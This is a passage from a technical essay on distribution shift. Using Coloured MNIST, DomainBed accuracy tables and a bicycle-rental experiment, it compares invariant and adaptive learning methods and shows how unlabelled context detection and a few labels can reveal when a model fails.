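The theorem shows that such a learner exists, but not that ICRM's training finds it. In the two training environments, the best thresholds are 2 and 3. A network could learn to put the threshold halfway between the clusters, or to use 2 when the average input is below 2.5 and 3 otherwise. Both rules are optimal in training, but the second is wrong half the time in the environment with means of 10 and 14.

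An extension covers inputs that are smooth, reversible transformations of Gaussian variables, but that is still a strong assumption about photographs. Unlabelled inputs also cannot confirm that a new hospital lies in a training cell, because γ and δ produce the same inputs and perhaps only one of them is in such a cell.

### A colour that changes its meaning

Coloured MNIST tests what happens when the relationship between colour and label reverses. The model has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that relies on shape alone can be right at most 75% of the time. Each image also has one of two colours, which agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment, 80% in the second and 10% in the third.

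In the usual version of the test, the model trains on the first two environments, where colour is a better guide than shape. If it follows colour in the third, it is right only 10% of the time. DomainBed also holds out each of the other two environments in turn. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's three ways of choosing a model's settings.

| Data for choosing settings | Method | Tested on 90% | Tested on 80% | Tested on 10% | Average |
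|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | ERM | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| | ARM | 82.0 | 76.5 | 10.2 | 56.2 |
| Held-out training environment | ERM | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| | ARM | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.2 | 36.8 |
| Test environment | ERM | 71.8 | 72.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| | ARM | 84.9 | 76.8 | 27.9 | 63.2 |

Under the first rule, ARM has the highest average of the 14 methods. It also ranks first under that rule in the later comparison in *Fishr* (2021), which includes more methods, but only fifth when the settings are chosen using labelled test data. Zhang and colleagues explain the good result by saying that an adaptive model can use information about the current environment to decide how to treat colour, whereas an invariant model would have to ignore colour.

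The 82.0% result supports this explanation. For that test, ARM trained on the 80% and 10% environments, in which colour has opposite meanings. Averaged over the two, colour agrees with the label 45% of the time, so a fixed predictor trained on the pooled data would gain almost nothing in accuracy from using it. ARM exceeded 75%, the most that shape alone allows, so it must have used colour. It had learned from the training environments that the way to use colour depends on the context.

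The explanation doesn't apply to the reversed environment, where ARM scores 10.2%. Following colour was the best policy in both training environments, so ARM had no chance to learn that the link between colour and label could reverse. None of the 14 methods exceeds 10.5% there under the first rule, so the failure isn't peculiar to adaptation. Adaptation did no worse than ERM on this data set, but it had little room to do worse because ERM was already following colour almost every time.

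Tuning an adaptive model by holding out a training environment fails badly here, though it is normally sensible. Suppose the final test is on the 90% environment. The tuning rule trains a model on the 80% environment and checks it on the 10% one, then does the reverse. A model that has learned to use colour is right about 10% of the time in the first check and 20% in the second. A model that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the rule selects it. This probably explains the scores of 50% in the table. With dozens of environments, one contradictory environment would have much less influence on the choice.

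### Could unlabelled images reveal the reversal?

Whether any adaptive model could succeed in the reversed environment depends on whether its unlabelled images look different. They do, if colour depends on the digit's shape only through the label. Let c be how often colour agrees with the label. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, so colour and shape point to the same class with probability

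m = 0.75c + 0.25(1 − c) = 0.25 + 0.5c.

The value of m is 70% and 65% in the two training environments and 30% in the reversed one. A model that can recognise digits can measure it without labels. In a context of 50 images, m has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a fall from 65% to 30% would be easy to detect.

Rearranging the formula gives c = 2m − 0.5. The two training environments give two points on this line, and extending it to m = 30% gives c = 10%, which is correct. A model that made this inference would predict the opposite of what colour suggests and be right 90% of the time, better than any invariant model.

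Training is unlikely to produce such a model, for two reasons. First, following colour is the best policy in both training environments, so telling them apart lowers the loss only by helping the model set its confidence. Second, even if the model learns the right confidence at m = 65% and m = 70%, countless curves of confidence against m pass through those two points, with very different values at m = 30%.

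The inference also assumes that shape is stable, which the images cannot confirm. Colour and shape would also agree 30% of the time if colour were still right 90% of the time but shape had reversed to being right only 25% of the time. The unlabelled images show that one of the two clues has changed its meaning, but not which one. A developer who knows that shape is stable could build that into the model, in the spirit of Goddard and Xiang's work on partial invariance.

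### Switching to a safer model

An unfamiliar context may be detectable even when the model cannot interpret it. Müller and colleagues detect such contexts using the context summary that their context-aware model already computes. They measure the distance from a new context's summary to its nearest neighbours among the training summaries, and treat the context as a new environment if that distance is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that a chosen percentage of familiar contexts fall below it.

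On coloured MNIST, they use the result to choose between two fixed models: a baseline that relies on colour and works well in familiar environments, and an invariant model that uses only shape. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Familiar environments | Reversed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.6 | 10.2 |
| Invariant | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Switching, based on a context | 84.1 | 73.1 |
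| Switching, based on one image | 84.0 | 14.0 |

Switching based on a context keeps nearly all of the baseline's accuracy where colour is reliable and all of the invariant model's accuracy where it is not. Switching based on a single image hardly helps. If the images that trigger a switch are otherwise typical, these scores imply that the single-image detector flagged about 5% of familiar images and 6% of reversed ones. This is expected, because images whose colour and shape disagree are common in every environment, and only their proportion changes.

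Switching works only if there is a good model to switch to, and Müller and colleagues assume that the invariant model is given. They suggest that invariant risk minimisation could supply one. In DomainBed, however, that method scored 10.2% in the reversed environment when its settings were chosen using only training data, and 58.5% even when they were chosen using labelled test data. Switching to the model that scored 10.2% would gain nothing.

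An unfamiliar context can also be harmless. If colour agreed with the label every time, colour and shape would agree in 75% of images, slightly more than in training. A sensitive detector might then switch to the invariant model and reduce accuracy from 100% to 75%. A detector could also miss a harmful context, since the summaries of a type 4 writer look normal. The distance between summaries measures a change in p(x), but the developer needs to know whether the labelling rule has changed in a way the model can't handle.

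### An unseen winter

Sometimes there is no safer model. In another experiment, Müller and colleagues predict bicycle rentals from the weather, with each season as an environment. They train on spring, summer and autumn and test on winter. They measure detection by the probability that a winter example gets a higher novelty score than a familiar one. A useless detector would get 50%.

| Model | Squared error, familiar seasons | Squared error, winter | Detection of winter |
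|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.21 | 6.08 | 58.2% |
| Context-aware | 2.09 | 5.7 | 100% |

The context-aware model separates winter from the other seasons perfectly, but its squared error is 2.7 times as high in winter. Its advantage over the baseline in winter is no larger than the reported uncertainty of 0.4. The model can detect from the context that the weather is unlike anything in training, but even another month of weather reports would contain no information about how many people still cycle in such weather.

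Perfect detection adds little here, because the date alone would identify the change equally well. Detection would be more useful for unannounced changes, such as a replaced sensor or a hospital's new scanner. The system could then withhold its predictions, pass the cases to a person or ask for labels.

Even a few labels can reveal failures that unlabelled inputs do not. On coloured MNIST, suppose a developer labels ten images from each new environment and stops using the baseline if it gets five or fewer right. If the baseline's accuracy is 84.6%, the developer would wrongly reject it about 1% of the time. If its accuracy is 10.2%, the developer would almost never keep it. A single labelled character would be enough to identify the type 4 writer. This is compatible with Dwork and colleagues' finding that a small labelled sample does not reduce the training data needed in the worst case,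 because checking an existing model takes far fewer labels than learning a new one. For bicycle rentals, labelling takes no extra work, since the operator knows each day's total by the evening. After one winter, those records can become a fourth training environment.
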